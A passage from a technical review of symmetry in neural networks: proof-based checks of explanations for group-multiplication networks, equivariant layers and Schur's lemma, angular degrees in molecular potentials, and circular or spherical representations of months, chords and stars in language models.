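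The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. For another 45, the guarantee was 0%, and inspection confirmed that these networks depart from the explanation. In some, the vector u differs between neurons, and these networks tend to have a higher loss and larger weights, as if training had stopped at a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of vectors have no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum over pairs, but do not know how the networks reach high accuracy.

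The remaining ten networks fit the explanation but received weaker guarantees. Based on the reported averages, these guarantees must have averaged between about 54% and 77%. The explanation covers an even smaller share of networks on some other groups, as 48% of those trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5 did not fit it.

Wu and colleagues got no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. A program based only on cosets returned a guarantee of 0% for every network, because it had to use the worst case for everything the coset explanation leaves unspecified, including the exact values on each coset. The coset explanation could still be correct, since a researcher has to choose how to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and a 0% guarantee may reflect a poor choice. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, because it holds however the researcher arrived at it.

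*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity, but they remain hard to obtain for larger networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automated verifiers to find parts of image networks that provably agree with the whole network over a range of inputs. For language models, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved bounds on how much simplified replacements can differ from the original layers. They could do this only one layer at a time because current verifiers cannot handle a whole model.

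### What the matrix account got right

The matrix account was right about what information the neurons provide to the output. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrix of the product ab in the standard irrep from the neurons of their S5 network, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. When they replaced the neurons' output with the exact matrices, the loss fell by 70%.

Coset neurons would give the same results. One entry of the 5 × 5 matrix of ab shows whether ab sends object 1 to place 2. The usual way to compute that entry is to multiply five pairs of numbers from the matrices of a and b and add the products, but at most one of the products is 1 and the rest are 0. A coset neuron detects whether any of them is 1 by comparing two places, so the network can compute the matrix of ab without multiplying any entries.

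Chughtai and colleagues explained how the neurons do this only for the sign irrep. They expected larger matrices to work similarly, but they had also seen a hint of the alternative. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the shuffles clustered into cosets of a 12-element subgroup. The plotting method involves randomness and the subgroup changed from run to run, so they could not tell whether the clusters meant anything.

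Their measurements fit the coset neuron closely. The table compares the variance shares of their standard-irrep neurons with those of the neuron in the worked example, which follow from its 25 combinations of places:

| Part of the neuron's output | Calculated for the coset neuron | Measured in the S5 network |
|---|---|---|
| Left input | 38.8% | 39.6% |
| Right input | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| Product | 11.8% | 11.3% |
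| Remainder | 10.6% | 12.1% |

A coset neuron would produce most of the remainder even when working as intended, whereas Chughtai and colleagues suspected that the remainder was a by-product of imperfect multiplication. Other kinds of neuron might give similar figures, so the match alone does not show which mechanism the network uses.

The scores also depart from the matrix account, which predicts that they should be proportional to traces. The traces are equal for all ten wrong answers that are one swap away from the correct one, but in the 25-neuron circuit those answers score between 2 and 8 below the correct one. Traces explain only 53% of the variance in the circuit's scores. Outside the clocks, Chughtai and colleagues had measured between 25% and 85%.

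Cosets cannot explain the networks for every group, since a clock with a prime number of hours has none that a network could use. McCracken and colleagues extend the explanation to clocks by using approximate cosets, which are sets of hours that a neuron treats almost alike. On a 66-hour clock, a wave of frequency 11 is constant on cosets because it has the same value at hours that are six apart. On a 67-hour clock, which has no such cosets, a wave of the same frequency has nearly equal values at hours that are six apart. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in both fully connected networks and transformers fit this description on clocks of many sizes. They leave its extension to all groups as an open conjecture.

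## Networks with symmetry built in

A network trained to add from a table of examples may or may not learn the table's symmetry. An equivariant network has the symmetry built into its layers. This determines exactly which features the network can use, regardless of training, but not which of them it will use once trained.

### Schur's lemma

The restriction on a linear layer comes from Schur's lemma, which states that an equivariant linear map between two irreps is either zero or invertible. If such a map sends a vector to zero, it also sends every transformed copy of that vector to zero, so the inputs it sends to zero form a subspace that the group's matrices never leave. An irrep has only two such subspaces, the zero vector and the whole space, so the map either sends everything to zero or sends different inputs to different outputs. By the same argument, its outputs are either only zero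 or the whole second irrep. A nonzero map is therefore invertible, and the two irreps are the same up to a change of coordinates. If the irreps are not the same in this sense, the only equivariant linear map between them is zero.

In an equivariant network, a block of weights between two copies of the same irrep has one, two or four parameters that training can adjust, depending on the type of irrep (Behboodi, Cesa and Cohen, 2022, *A PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Equivariant Networks*). The block for a frequency on a clock has two, because the layer can change the wave's height and shift it around the clock.

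The lemma can greatly reduce the number of free parameters in a layer. Suppose a layer turns a list of n numbers into another, and reordering the input must reorder the output in the same way. Without this restriction, the layer would have n² independent weights. But a reordering can move any position to any other, so all the weights from a position to itself must be equal. It can also move any pair of different positions to any other such pair, so all the remaining weights must be equal to one another. This leaves two free parameters, however long the list is, as Gibson, Tubbenhauer and Williamson (2024) point out in *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory*.

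Counting irreps gives the same answer. A list of n entries splits into two irreps, the average and the entries' deviations from that average. If a is the weight from a position to itself and b the weight between different positions, the layer multiplies the average by a + (n − 1)b and the deviations by a − b. Training can set either factor to zero. When a equals b, for example, the deviations disappear and the layer uses only one of the two permitted irreps.

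### How a nonlinearity moves signal between irreps

Schur's lemma prevents an equivariant linear layer from turning one frequency into another, but a nonlinear step such as ReLU can add new frequencies. On a five-hour clock, a wave of frequency 1 has the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU replaces the two negative values with zero. The result is the sum of a constant of 0.32, a wave of frequency 1 with height 0.48 and a wave of frequency 2 with height 0.20, which was absent from the original. ReLU preserves the symmetry, because rotating the values before or after applying it gives the same list.

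Gibson and colleagues show that, for finite groups, a nonzero equivariant piecewise linear map from one irrep to another exists exactly when every group element that does nothing in the first irrep also does nothing in the second. A piecewise linear map consists of finitely many linear pieces, as ReLU does. On a 12-hour clock, turning a wave of frequency 2 by six hours leaves it unchanged, so anything an equivariant network computes from that wave must also be unchanged by a six-hour turn. Waves of frequency 4 and 6 meet this condition, but waves of frequency 1, 3 and 5 do not.

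A faithful irrep can reach every other irrep, so on a clock with a prime number of hours, signal can pass from any nonzero frequency to any other frequency. The trivial irrep, frequency 0, can reach only itself. The main limit on a whole network is therefore which irreps its input contains. For example, a network on a 12-hour clock that receives only frequency 2 cannot produce frequency 1, however many layers it has.

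Symmetries with a continuous range of angles are more restrictive. Aiello (2026), in *Piecewise Linear Equivariant Maps for Compact Groups*, proves that for a connected group, such as the rotations of a circle or of three-dimensional space, equivariant piecewise linear maps cannot carry signal between two different nontrivial irreps. In the plane, this is because the pieces of such a map meet along finitely many straight edges, and no finite set of straight edges stays the same under every rotation. Multiplication can carry signal between irreps. As (x, y) turns once, (x² − y², 2xy) turns twice, so products of frequency 1 give frequency 2. Many networks for molecules mix irreps this way.

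### What a design can distinguish

A symmetric network may give the same output for some pairs of different inputs, whatever its weights are. In *Separation Power of Equivariant Neural Networks*, Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2025) work out which pairs a design can separate with at least one setting of its weights. Their results cover networks in which a finite group acts by permuting the entries of each layer and a nonlinearity is applied to each entry.

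All non-polynomial nonlinearities, including ReLU, are equally good at separating inputs. Extra depth helps only up to a threshold, and adding copies of a feature type the network already has does not help. Changing the feature type can help, and the types form a hierarchy that follows the subgroups of the symmetry group.

Pacini and colleagues consider, among other cases, a network that reads a graph as an n × n table of connections and respects every reordering of the nodes. For more than three nodes, a linear layer that maps one such table to another has 15 free parameters. They prove that these networks distinguish the same graphs as the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a classical procedure. These networks cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate rings of three, because every node has two neighbours in both graphs.

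Separation power, like the permitted set, is a property of the design, so a trained network may still fail to distinguish inputs that its design could separate. The theory also does not cover networks that multiply irreps, which include most of the networks whose features researchers have varied systematically.

### Raising the maximum degree in molecular models

An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. The rotations of three-dimensional space have one irrep of dimension 2l + 1 for each degree l = 0, 1, 2, .... Degree 0 is a plain number, degree 1 is a vector, and higher degrees describe finer directional patterns. There are infinitely many degrees, so the network's designer has to choose a maximum.

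The clearest test of this choice comes from *NequIP*, an equivariant potential. *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (2021) reports NequIP's error on ten small molecules after training with different maximum degrees. The table gives the average force error in meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström).

| Molecule | Degree 0 only | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
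|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 41.9 | 12.9 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Ethanol | 13.7 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Toluene | 27.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Uracil | 25.8 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Average of all ten | 27.1 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Adding vectors cuts the average error by 77%, adding degree 2 cuts it by another 34%, and adding degree 3 cuts it by only another 7%. In a separate experiment on liquid water, vectors also made the error fall faster as the training set grew, while higher degrees lowered the error without changing that rate. The pattern held after controlling for the number of weights.

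The benefit of higher angular degrees depends on what else the network can do. *MACE* (2022) introduced a potential that combines information from several neighbours at once. With only degree-0 messages between atoms, it performed about as well as an accurate equivariant network that combined atoms two at a time. *Degree Bounds for Separating Polynomial and Neural Invariants for Point Clouds* (2026) considers polynomials of the atoms' coordinates that do not change when we move, rotate or reorder the atoms. It proves that a simplified MACE can express all such polynomials up to degree D with angular degrees only up to D/2, provided that it can multiply up to D features together.

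Later experiments also found small or irregular gains. *Assessing zero-shot generalisation behaviour in graph-neural-network interatomic potentials* (2025) retrained a MACE model with maximum degrees of 0, 1 and 2 and found no clear relation between degree and error on a set of small molecules. The degree-0 version predicted the energies of toluene, aspirin and naphthalene better than the degree-1 version did. *ILMlip* (2026) varied a different part of the permitted set, the rotation-invariant products that a potential computes from its features. Allowing four times as many products raised the force error from 122.7 to 126.6 meV/Å.

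Such comparisons often change more than the list of types. *Geometric Algebra Meets Cartesian Tensors* (2026), for example, gives MACE 62 channels per degree when the maximum degree is 1, but only 28 when it is 3. The computation required also limits the choice of maximum degree, so a low maximum in a published model doesn't mean that higher degrees are useless. According to *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026), the computation for the standard products grows with the sixth power of the maximum degree, so degree 4 takes about 64 times as much as degree 2. Published designs rarely go above degree 4, which *EquiformerV3* (2026) uses. Most also apply the same maximum to every atom, as *E2Former-V3* (2026) points out, so an average over atoms can hide a few that need a higher one.

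Each of these experiments trains a new network with a different list of permitted types. The new network can learn another way to do the same job, so the experiments don't show what a trained network ignores. If accuracy stops improving at degree 2, a network doesn't need degree 3 to reach that accuracy. But a network that has degree 3 available may still use it for much of its computation, and would then fail without it. To find out, researchers have to remove channels from a trained network.

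### Removing channels from a trained network

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Do Tensor Product Paths Matter?*, using NequIP models with five layers and a maximum degree of 3. In each layer, the network multiplies a neighbouring atom's features by a pattern that describes the direction to that neighbour. A path is one permitted combination of degrees for the feature, the pattern and the result. For example, one path multiplies two vectors to give a number. These models have 174 paths.

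The researchers removed one path at a time from four models, each trained on crystals with a different kind of symmetry, and measured the increase in force error. The table gives the average increase per path for each degree of the direction pattern.

| Crystals in the training data | Pattern of degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octahedral cubic | 20.3% | 0.38% | 0.30% | 0.34% |
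| Tetrahedral cubic | 77.7% | 3.17% | 2.77% | 3.36% |
| Medium symmetry | 48.5% | 1.88% | 1.64% | 1.26% |
| Low symmetry | 21.1% | 0.96% | 0.50% | 0.66% |

Paths with a pattern of degree 0, which use only the distance to the neighbour, matter far more than the others. But 153 of the 174 paths use direction, and when one of these is removed, the rest might compensate. Removing them one at a time would then understate their importance.

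Wang and colleagues therefore also removed many paths together. Using training data, they ranked the paths by how strongly the force error responded to small changes in their weights, then removed the lowest 60%, or 104 paths, without retraining. They chose the fraction on validation data and measured the final error on data used for neither the ranking nor that choice. For two of the models, they later tried other ways of choosing 104 paths.

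| Model | Force error before | After removing the lowest-ranked 60% | Increase | Increase with random paths from the same layers | Increase with the smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium titanate | 23.68 | 24.02 | 1.4% | – | – |
| Octahedral cubic | 229.19 | 229.28 | 0.04% | 32% | 221% |
| Low symmetry | 167.22 | 170.27 | 1.8% | 125% | 307% |

Keeping 70 of the 174 permitted paths is enough to hold the error within 2% of its original value. Fewer may be enough, since the largest fraction removed was 60%. The random removals show that the result depends on which paths are removed. Removing the paths with the smallest weights did the most damage, so the size of a path's weights was a poor guide to how much the model used it. The octahedral model's near-perfect score calls for some caution, because its error was already almost ten times that of the calcium titanate model, and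 removing paths can do less harm to a model that has learned little fine detail.

For aspirin, by contrast, the error began to rise once between 20% and 25% of the paths had been removed, and at 60% it was 13.8 times the original. The researchers ranked and tested this model's paths on the same data, which would normally understate the error. Yet in the earlier retraining experiment, lowering the maximum degree from 3 to 2 had raised the force error on aspirin only from 8.5 to 8.7. The two experiments removed different things, since the discarded paths were not all of degree 3. Still, a trained network can depend on most of its paths even for a molecule where the highest degree adds almost nothing.

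### Permitted paths that carry no signal

Wang and colleagues also identify a reason a permitted path may do nothing. In calcium titanate's ideal structure, six oxygen atoms surround each titanium atom, one in each direction along three perpendicular axes. In the first layer, the network uses only each neighbour's type, distance and direction. The six oxygens have the same type and distance, so the network gives them the same weight and adds up their direction patterns.

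The degree-1 patterns cancel because the six directions form opposite pairs. One degree-2 pattern is 3x² − 1, where x is the direction's component along the first axis. It equals 2 for the two oxygens on that axis and −1 for the other four, so the sum is zero. The other degree-2 patterns and all the degree-3 patterns also cancel. A first-layer path that relies on patterns of these degrees therefore carries no signal from this group of atoms, whatever its weights.

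In general, the symmetries of the atom's surroundings only swap the neighbours, so they leave the sum of the neighbours' patterns unchanged. If the irrep of degree l has no part that those symmetries leave unchanged, the sum for that degree must be zero. Four neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron cancel degrees 1 and 2 but allow degree 3. In later layers, the neighbours carry directional features of their own, so the exact cancellation no longer applies. Around an ideal octahedron, 31 of the 34 kinds of path can then carry signal.

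The researchers expected the early cancellation to make directional paths less important throughout the network when the crystal is close to its ideal shape. They tested one calcium titanate model on structures at 2,000 kelvin, which are nearly cubic, and at 1,000 kelvin, which are more distorted. Removing a path of degree 1 did 1.38 times as much relative damage in the distorted structures as in the nearly cubic ones. The factor was 1.07 for degree 2 and 1.69 for degree 3. However, it was also 1.23 for degree 0, which cancellation does not affect, so the result for degree 2 is weak support. The proof applies only to the first layer, and none of the 104 removable paths is in that layer, so they are not direct evidence for the effect either.

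The same geometry can make high degrees necessary. Around an ideal octahedron, the first directional pattern that does not cancel has degree 4. Abbott and colleagues trained MACE models to predict a quantity from electronic-structure theory for slightly disordered gold, whose atoms have nearly octahedral surroundings. The target had components up to degree 6. They trained each model on one 64-atom structure and tested it on 99 others. The models could sometimes produce components above their maximum degree by multiplying lower ones. They could fit these components on the training structure, but on new structures they often did no better than predicting zero. Only components up to the maximum degree generalized to new structures. The accuracy gained on small molecules would have been a misleading guide to the degrees a network needs for this target.

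Few studies have measured channel use directly. Wang and colleagues measured it only in NequIP, not in MACE or other designs. Designers of rotation-equivariant image networks also choose which irreps each hidden layer contains and how many copies of each. The framework of Weiler and Cesa (2019), on which Behboodi and colleagues build, makes this choice explicit. Comparing how accurate these designs are would show which irreps help, but not which ones a trained network needs.

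### Networks that learn a symmetry in part

Networks without built-in symmetry can learn some of it from data. *LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) reports that Olah and colleagues found features related by rotation, hue and scale in an ordinary image network in 2020. It also describes a method by Gruver and colleagues (2022) for measuring how far a network departs from a symmetry that the researcher specifies. The method computes how the network's output responds to an infinitesimal transformation of the input.

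Moskalev and colleagues instead search for the symmetry. They consider all small linear distortions of an image, each described by four numbers, and find the one that changes the network's output least. They applied this to ordinary networks trained to recognise handwritten digits at any angle. In a six-layer network, the distortion they found was close to a pure rotation. In a two-layer network with a quarter as many parameters, it also included some stretching and shearing, and neither network became fully invariant.

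For molecules, *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer called PET, which has no built-in rotation symmetry and learns from randomly rotated examples. The paper measures PET's equivariance error by rotating the input, rotating the prediction back and computing how much the result varies over all rotations. In the median case, this error was 10% of the prediction error for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stresses.

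Domina and colleagues also split the network's internal features into irreps and tracked each irrep's share of the features' squared size during training. Degree 0 dominated before training, and low degrees still dominated at the end, although the features that describe pairs of atoms contained some higher degrees. These shares show which irreps are present, not which ones the network uses, though Domina and colleagues suggest that they indicate which degrees an equivariant network needs. Part of the dominance of low degrees comes from the network's design, since it was there before training.

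This preference kept the standard version of PET from learning a harder target, the degree-8 part of a molecule's electron density. When the researchers trained it on that part alone, it learned to predict zero. Its inputs were distances and vectors, which have degrees 0 and 1. Adding inputs up to degree 2 did not help, but with inputs up to degree 4 or 8 PET learned the target. PET's design allows degree-8 features, and the version with inputs up to degree 4 had to build them itself. The standard version did not build them in 2,000 passes through the data.

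An analysis tool with built-in symmetry can make a network's learned symmetry look more exact than it is. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that approximates another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, and Erdogan and Lucic proposed equivariant versions in 2025. If such a version forces the features of a rotated image to be a rearrangement of the original image's features, they will follow that rule even where the network's activations do not. To learn how symmetric the network itself is, a researcher would need to measure its equivariance error directly and check how much of the activations the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

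## Shapes in language models predicted from symmetric word statistics

Equivariant networks are designed to have a symmetry. Language models are not designed around the cycle of the calendar, but Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that the months lie on a circle in their activations. This symmetry may come from the training text, where January and February appear near each other about as often as November and December do. If the same holds for all pairs of months that are equally far apart in the yearly cycle, the word statistics have the same symmetry as the hours on a 12-hour clock.

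In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circle from this regularity. They prove their results for word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, learned only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. They compare the predictions with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B.

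### From word counts to circles

Let P_i and P_j be the frequencies of two words in a text, and P_ij the probability of finding them together within a short window. The derivation starts from a table with one entry for each pair of words:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The entry is zero if the two words meet as often as they would by chance, positive if they meet more often and negative if they meet less often. In an earlier paper, Karkada and others showed that word2vec, a standard method for training word embeddings, roughly amounts to choosing word vectors whose dot products reproduce this table. (The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.)

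Vectors with fewer entries than there are words cannot reproduce the whole table. The best approximation uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by the table scales every entry by the same factor, called its eigenvalue. The embedding keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and uses each as one dimension, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

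The months occupy a 12 × 12 block of the table. If the symmetry is exact, each entry depends only on the gap between the two months, so seven numbers, C(0) to C(6), fill all 144 places. The function C is called the co-occurrence kernel. Multiplying a list of 12 numbers by this block replaces each month's number with a weighted sum of all 12, and the weights depend only on how far away each month is. Like averaging neighbours on a clock face, this changes only the height and not the frequency of a wave. For frequency k, the height changes by the factor

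λ_k = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12),

where the sum runs over all 12 shifts d, and a shift of seven months counts as a gap of five.

The waves are therefore the eigenvectors, and the λ_k are their eigenvalues. The cosine and sine waves of frequency k share an eigenvalue, so they give month m the coordinates cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12), both multiplied by √λ_k and a constant. These points lie on a circle, with each month 30k degrees further round than the last. A three-dimensional plot of the months shows the first circle and one wave of the second, which together form a loop bent like a Pringle crisp.

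Nothing in this derivation is special to language. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, relates the principal components of physical systems on a regular grid to the waves that fit the grid, provided that shifting the grid leaves the statistics unchanged. (Principal components are the directions along which a set of points varies most.)

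### The list comes from the symmetry and the sizes from the kernel

The calendar's symmetry allows the same six nontrivial frequencies as a 12-hour clock but does not determine how large each one is. Frequencies 1 to 5 have two dimensions each and frequency 6 has one, for a total of 11. The table below gives each frequency's share of the variance for three invented kernels with this symmetry.

| Frequency | Kernel halves with each month of gap | Kernel is a single cosine wave over the year | Kernel is zero except for a month with itself |
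|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 100% | 18% |
| 2 | 22% | 0% | 18% |
| 3 | 13% | 0% | 18% |
| 4 | 9% | 0% | 18% |
| 5 | 8% | 0% | 18% |
| 6 | 4% | 0% | 9% |

With the second kernel, the months form a perfect circle and only one of the six permitted frequencies is present. With the third, every frequency is present at the level we would expect from random noise.

Karkada and colleagues found that the kernel for real months falls off roughly exponentially with the gap, as in the first column. For an exponential kernel, the radius of the circle for frequency k is close to √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²k²)), where σ is the kernel's range, measured so that the year has length 2. The radius shrinks as k grows, so the slowest waves have the largest circles. The exponential fits poorly only at C(0), which describes how often a month appears near itself. Changing C(0) alone adds the same amount to every eigenvalue,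 so it changes the sizes of the circles but not their order.

The embedding's dimension limits how many of these waves it can represent. A two-dimensional embedding of the months alone would keep only the first circle. A real embedding must also use its dimensions for every other pattern in the vocabulary, so it leaves out the months' weaker waves.

When a sequence has ends, the kernel can influence which waves appear as well as their sizes. Historical years, for example, do not wrap around, so shifting them all by a decade pushes some off the end of the list. Karkada and colleagues prove that an exponential kernel still gives waves for years, but the frequencies are no longer whole numbers, and they depend on σ. US states are harder still, because they are unevenly spaced. For these, the researchers chose a kernel's settings by eye and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors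 vary slowly across the map, and similar patterns appeared in word embeddings and in Gemma.

### Deleting the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months by setting every month–month entry of the table to zero, the value for words that co-occur only as often as chance predicts. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited only the table, not the text. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the deleted entries.

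The information must therefore come from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". In a smaller test, the researchers embedded only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs deleted, and the months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the numbers "one" to "seventeen", the months were in no clear order.

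Karkada and colleagues explain this with a model in which the time of year raises or lowers the frequency of many words. In this model, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries, however large the vocabulary is, so with enough seasonal words the deletion hardly affects the leading eigenvectors.

The embedding's limited dimension helps the circle survive the edit. In the idealised theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the edited table exactly, including the zeros, and the circle would disappear. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions keeps mainly the patterns that many words share, such as the seasons. The test removes part of the statistics that produce the embedding and does not alter the finished embedding. It helps explain where the circle comes from, but it is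 not an ablation and cannot show whether a model uses the circle.

### From the calendar to any group

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the argument from cycles to any finite group and to continuous symmetries such as the rotations of a sphere. They assume that moving two words by the same group element leaves their entry in the table unchanged. For a finite group, they also assume that exactly one group element takes any given word to any other, as exactly one shift takes March to August. They prove that the embedding's coordinates are then entries of the group's irrep matrices.

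As before, the kernel determines the sizes, but now it can also give parts of the same irrep different sizes. The matrices of a d-dimensional irrep have d columns. Each column supplies d dimensions of the embedding that share an eigenvalue, but different columns can have different eigenvalues. An embedding may therefore contain one column of an irrep at full strength and hardly any of another, so counting irreps can overstate how much of the permitted space the embedding occupies.

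Real text is never exactly symmetric. To measure how close it comes, Storan and colleagues replace each entry of the table with the average of all the entries that the symmetry would make equal. R² is the share of the table's variance that these averages reproduce, and it equals 1 for perfect symmetry. For the months in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, R² was 0.87.

The word "may" is usually a verb, and it occurred 19,115 times, about six times as often as a typical month name. The researchers therefore kept only occurrences next to another month name or in a position typical of a date, which left 3,129.

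The first four principal components of the months then formed two circles, for frequencies 1 and 2. Exact symmetry would give the two dimensions of each circle the same eigenvalue. The measured eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. The median step from one month to the next was 31° on the first circle and 66° on the second, where the theory predicts 30° and 60°.

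Storan and colleagues compared the predicted vectors with the real ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity averaged 0.96 over the months, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months' labels. Shuffled labels score above zero because the researchers first rotate each predicted circle to fit the data. Without the filter for "may", the similarity was 0.90. The match covers two of the six permitted frequencies, or four of the 11 dimensions.

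### Bach's chords and a prediction trimmed in advance

Storan and colleagues' second example uses chords instead of words. There are 24 major and minor triads, which are chords of three notes. Transposition moves every note of a chord up by the same number of semitones, and inversion mirrors the notes, which turns major chords into minor ones and minor chords into major ones. Together, these operations form the same 24-element group as the rotations and reflections of a regular 12-sided polygon.

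The researchers counted how often each pair of chords appeared within three places of each other in 371 Bach chorales, which contain about 24,000 chords in all. The symmetry explained 82% of the variance in the resulting table (R² = 0.822). None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords gave an R² close to this.

The R² for a symmetry means little without the number of free values in the averaged table, because a table with no averaging has an R² of 1. Requiring symmetry only under transposition leaves 26 free values and gives an R² of 0.830. Adding inversion reduces the free values to 19 but lowers R² by only 0.008, so the two symmetries together describe the chorales almost as well as transposition alone. By contrast, a model with independent circles for major and minor chords has 15 free values and an R² of 0.440.

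Held-out music is a better test. When Storan and colleagues estimated the table from only 12 chorales, the fully symmetric version predicted the embeddings of unseen chorales with a cosine similarity of 0.892, the highest of the eight models they compared. The table without averaging needed around 50 chorales to do as well. When estimated from half of all the chorales, the table without averaging did slightly better than the symmetric version, as expected if the symmetry is only approximate.

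The group has four one-dimensional irreps, including the trivial one, and five two-dimensional irreps, which correspond to frequencies 1 to 5. In each two-dimensional irrep, the major chords form one circle and the minor chords another, in the same plane and with the same radius. The angle between the two circles comes from the kernel. Each of the three leading planes of the embedding was dominated by a different irrep:

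| Plane | Dominant frequency | Share of the plane in that irrep (chance: 17%) | Cosine similarity to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 96% | 0.98 |
| Second | 2 | 87% | 0.94 |
| Third | 3 | 66% | 0.80 |

In the first plane, the chords form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. At frequency 5, each semitone moves a chord 150° around the circle. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours.

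Despite these close matches, symmetry did not predict the whole embedding. The symmetry permits eight nontrivial irreps with 23 dimensions. Storan and colleagues left the one-dimensional irreps out of their prediction because they already knew from measurement that these were weak in the data. That left five irreps before the comparison began, and the comparison covered three planes, or six dimensions. One of the omitted irreps gives every major chord +1 and every minor chord −1. In a collection where some pieces used only major chords and others only minor ones, this irrep could well be the largest, even though the symmetry would be the same.

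The cosine similarities are also not fully independent of the data, because the researchers estimated the kernel from the same table that produced the embeddings. They point out, too, that the irreps are guaranteed to appear once the table has the symmetry. The main empirical findings are therefore the fit's R² of 0.822 and its success on unseen chorales.

The theory does not guarantee this for transformers. Storan and colleagues also examined ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, and found the circle of fifths in one layer with a cosine similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled labels. But they chose that layer because its first two components were strongly concentrated in frequency 5, and they estimated the kernel from the layer's activations. The result shows that this layer has the symmetry, but not that co-occurrence produced it.

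### A sphere with more in it than a sphere

In the chord study, the researchers dropped permitted features before comparing prediction and data. Work on the night sky shows the opposite error. There, the first description of a representation leaves out permitted features that are present.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven language models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They recorded the residual stream, the list of activations that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They fitted a linear map from its eight largest principal components to the three coordinates of each object's position on a sphere, and tested the map on objects left out of the fit. In all models but one, the map explained up to 65–85% of the variance in position, with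 median errors as low as 12–21°. They concluded that the models represent the sky as a sphere.

Their fit maps the activations to three coordinates, so it recovers only the part of the activations that varies in proportion to those coordinates and misses any further dependence on position. They also compared the sphere with a flat map of the sky and with a three-dimensional map that includes distance, and found little sign of either, but they did not test for higher-order patterns on the sphere.

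The theory of Storan and colleagues predicts such patterns. If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the embedding consists of spherical harmonics, the spherical counterparts of waves. These harmonics are grouped by degree, and the groups have the same dimensions as the irreps that molecular models use. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the coordinates x, y and z, so alone they give a plain sphere. Degree 2 adds five harmonics, such as 3x² − 1, which have the same value at opposite points of the sky. Only a kernel proportional to the cosine of the angle would produce only degree 1.

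Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released. In Mistral Large 2, components 1 to 4 were mostly of degree 1 and components 5 to 8 mostly of degree 2, followed by degree 3. The best-fitting part of the first four components matched the predicted harmonics of degree 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. For degree 2, the figures were 0.73 and 0.17. Five of the seven models had clear harmonics in order of degree. The table gives the share of the variation in similarity between objects explained by the angle between them in the sky.

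| Model | Share explained by angle | Harmonics in order of degree |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | clear |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49% | clear |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48% | clear |
| Qwen3-32B | 44% | clear |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | clear |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 24% | borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | weak |

The original finding is still partly correct. Degree 1 is still the strongest, and position on the sphere still determines the other harmonics. These harmonics bend the sphere into further dimensions, much as frequency 2 bends the circle of months. The number of degrees present is unknown. The symmetry permits infinitely many, but the released data contain only 16 components per layer, and degrees 1 to 3 would already fill 15 of them.

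Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence explains their sphere, and the evidence on this is weaker. In the Wikipedia sample, the correlation between co-occurrence and closeness in the sky was 0.01, partly because star names such as Peacock and Mimosa have other meanings. Storan and colleagues then searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the correlation was statistically significant. In these books, the embeddings of 39 objects matched degree 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects, and degree 2 with 0.39, compared with 0.27.

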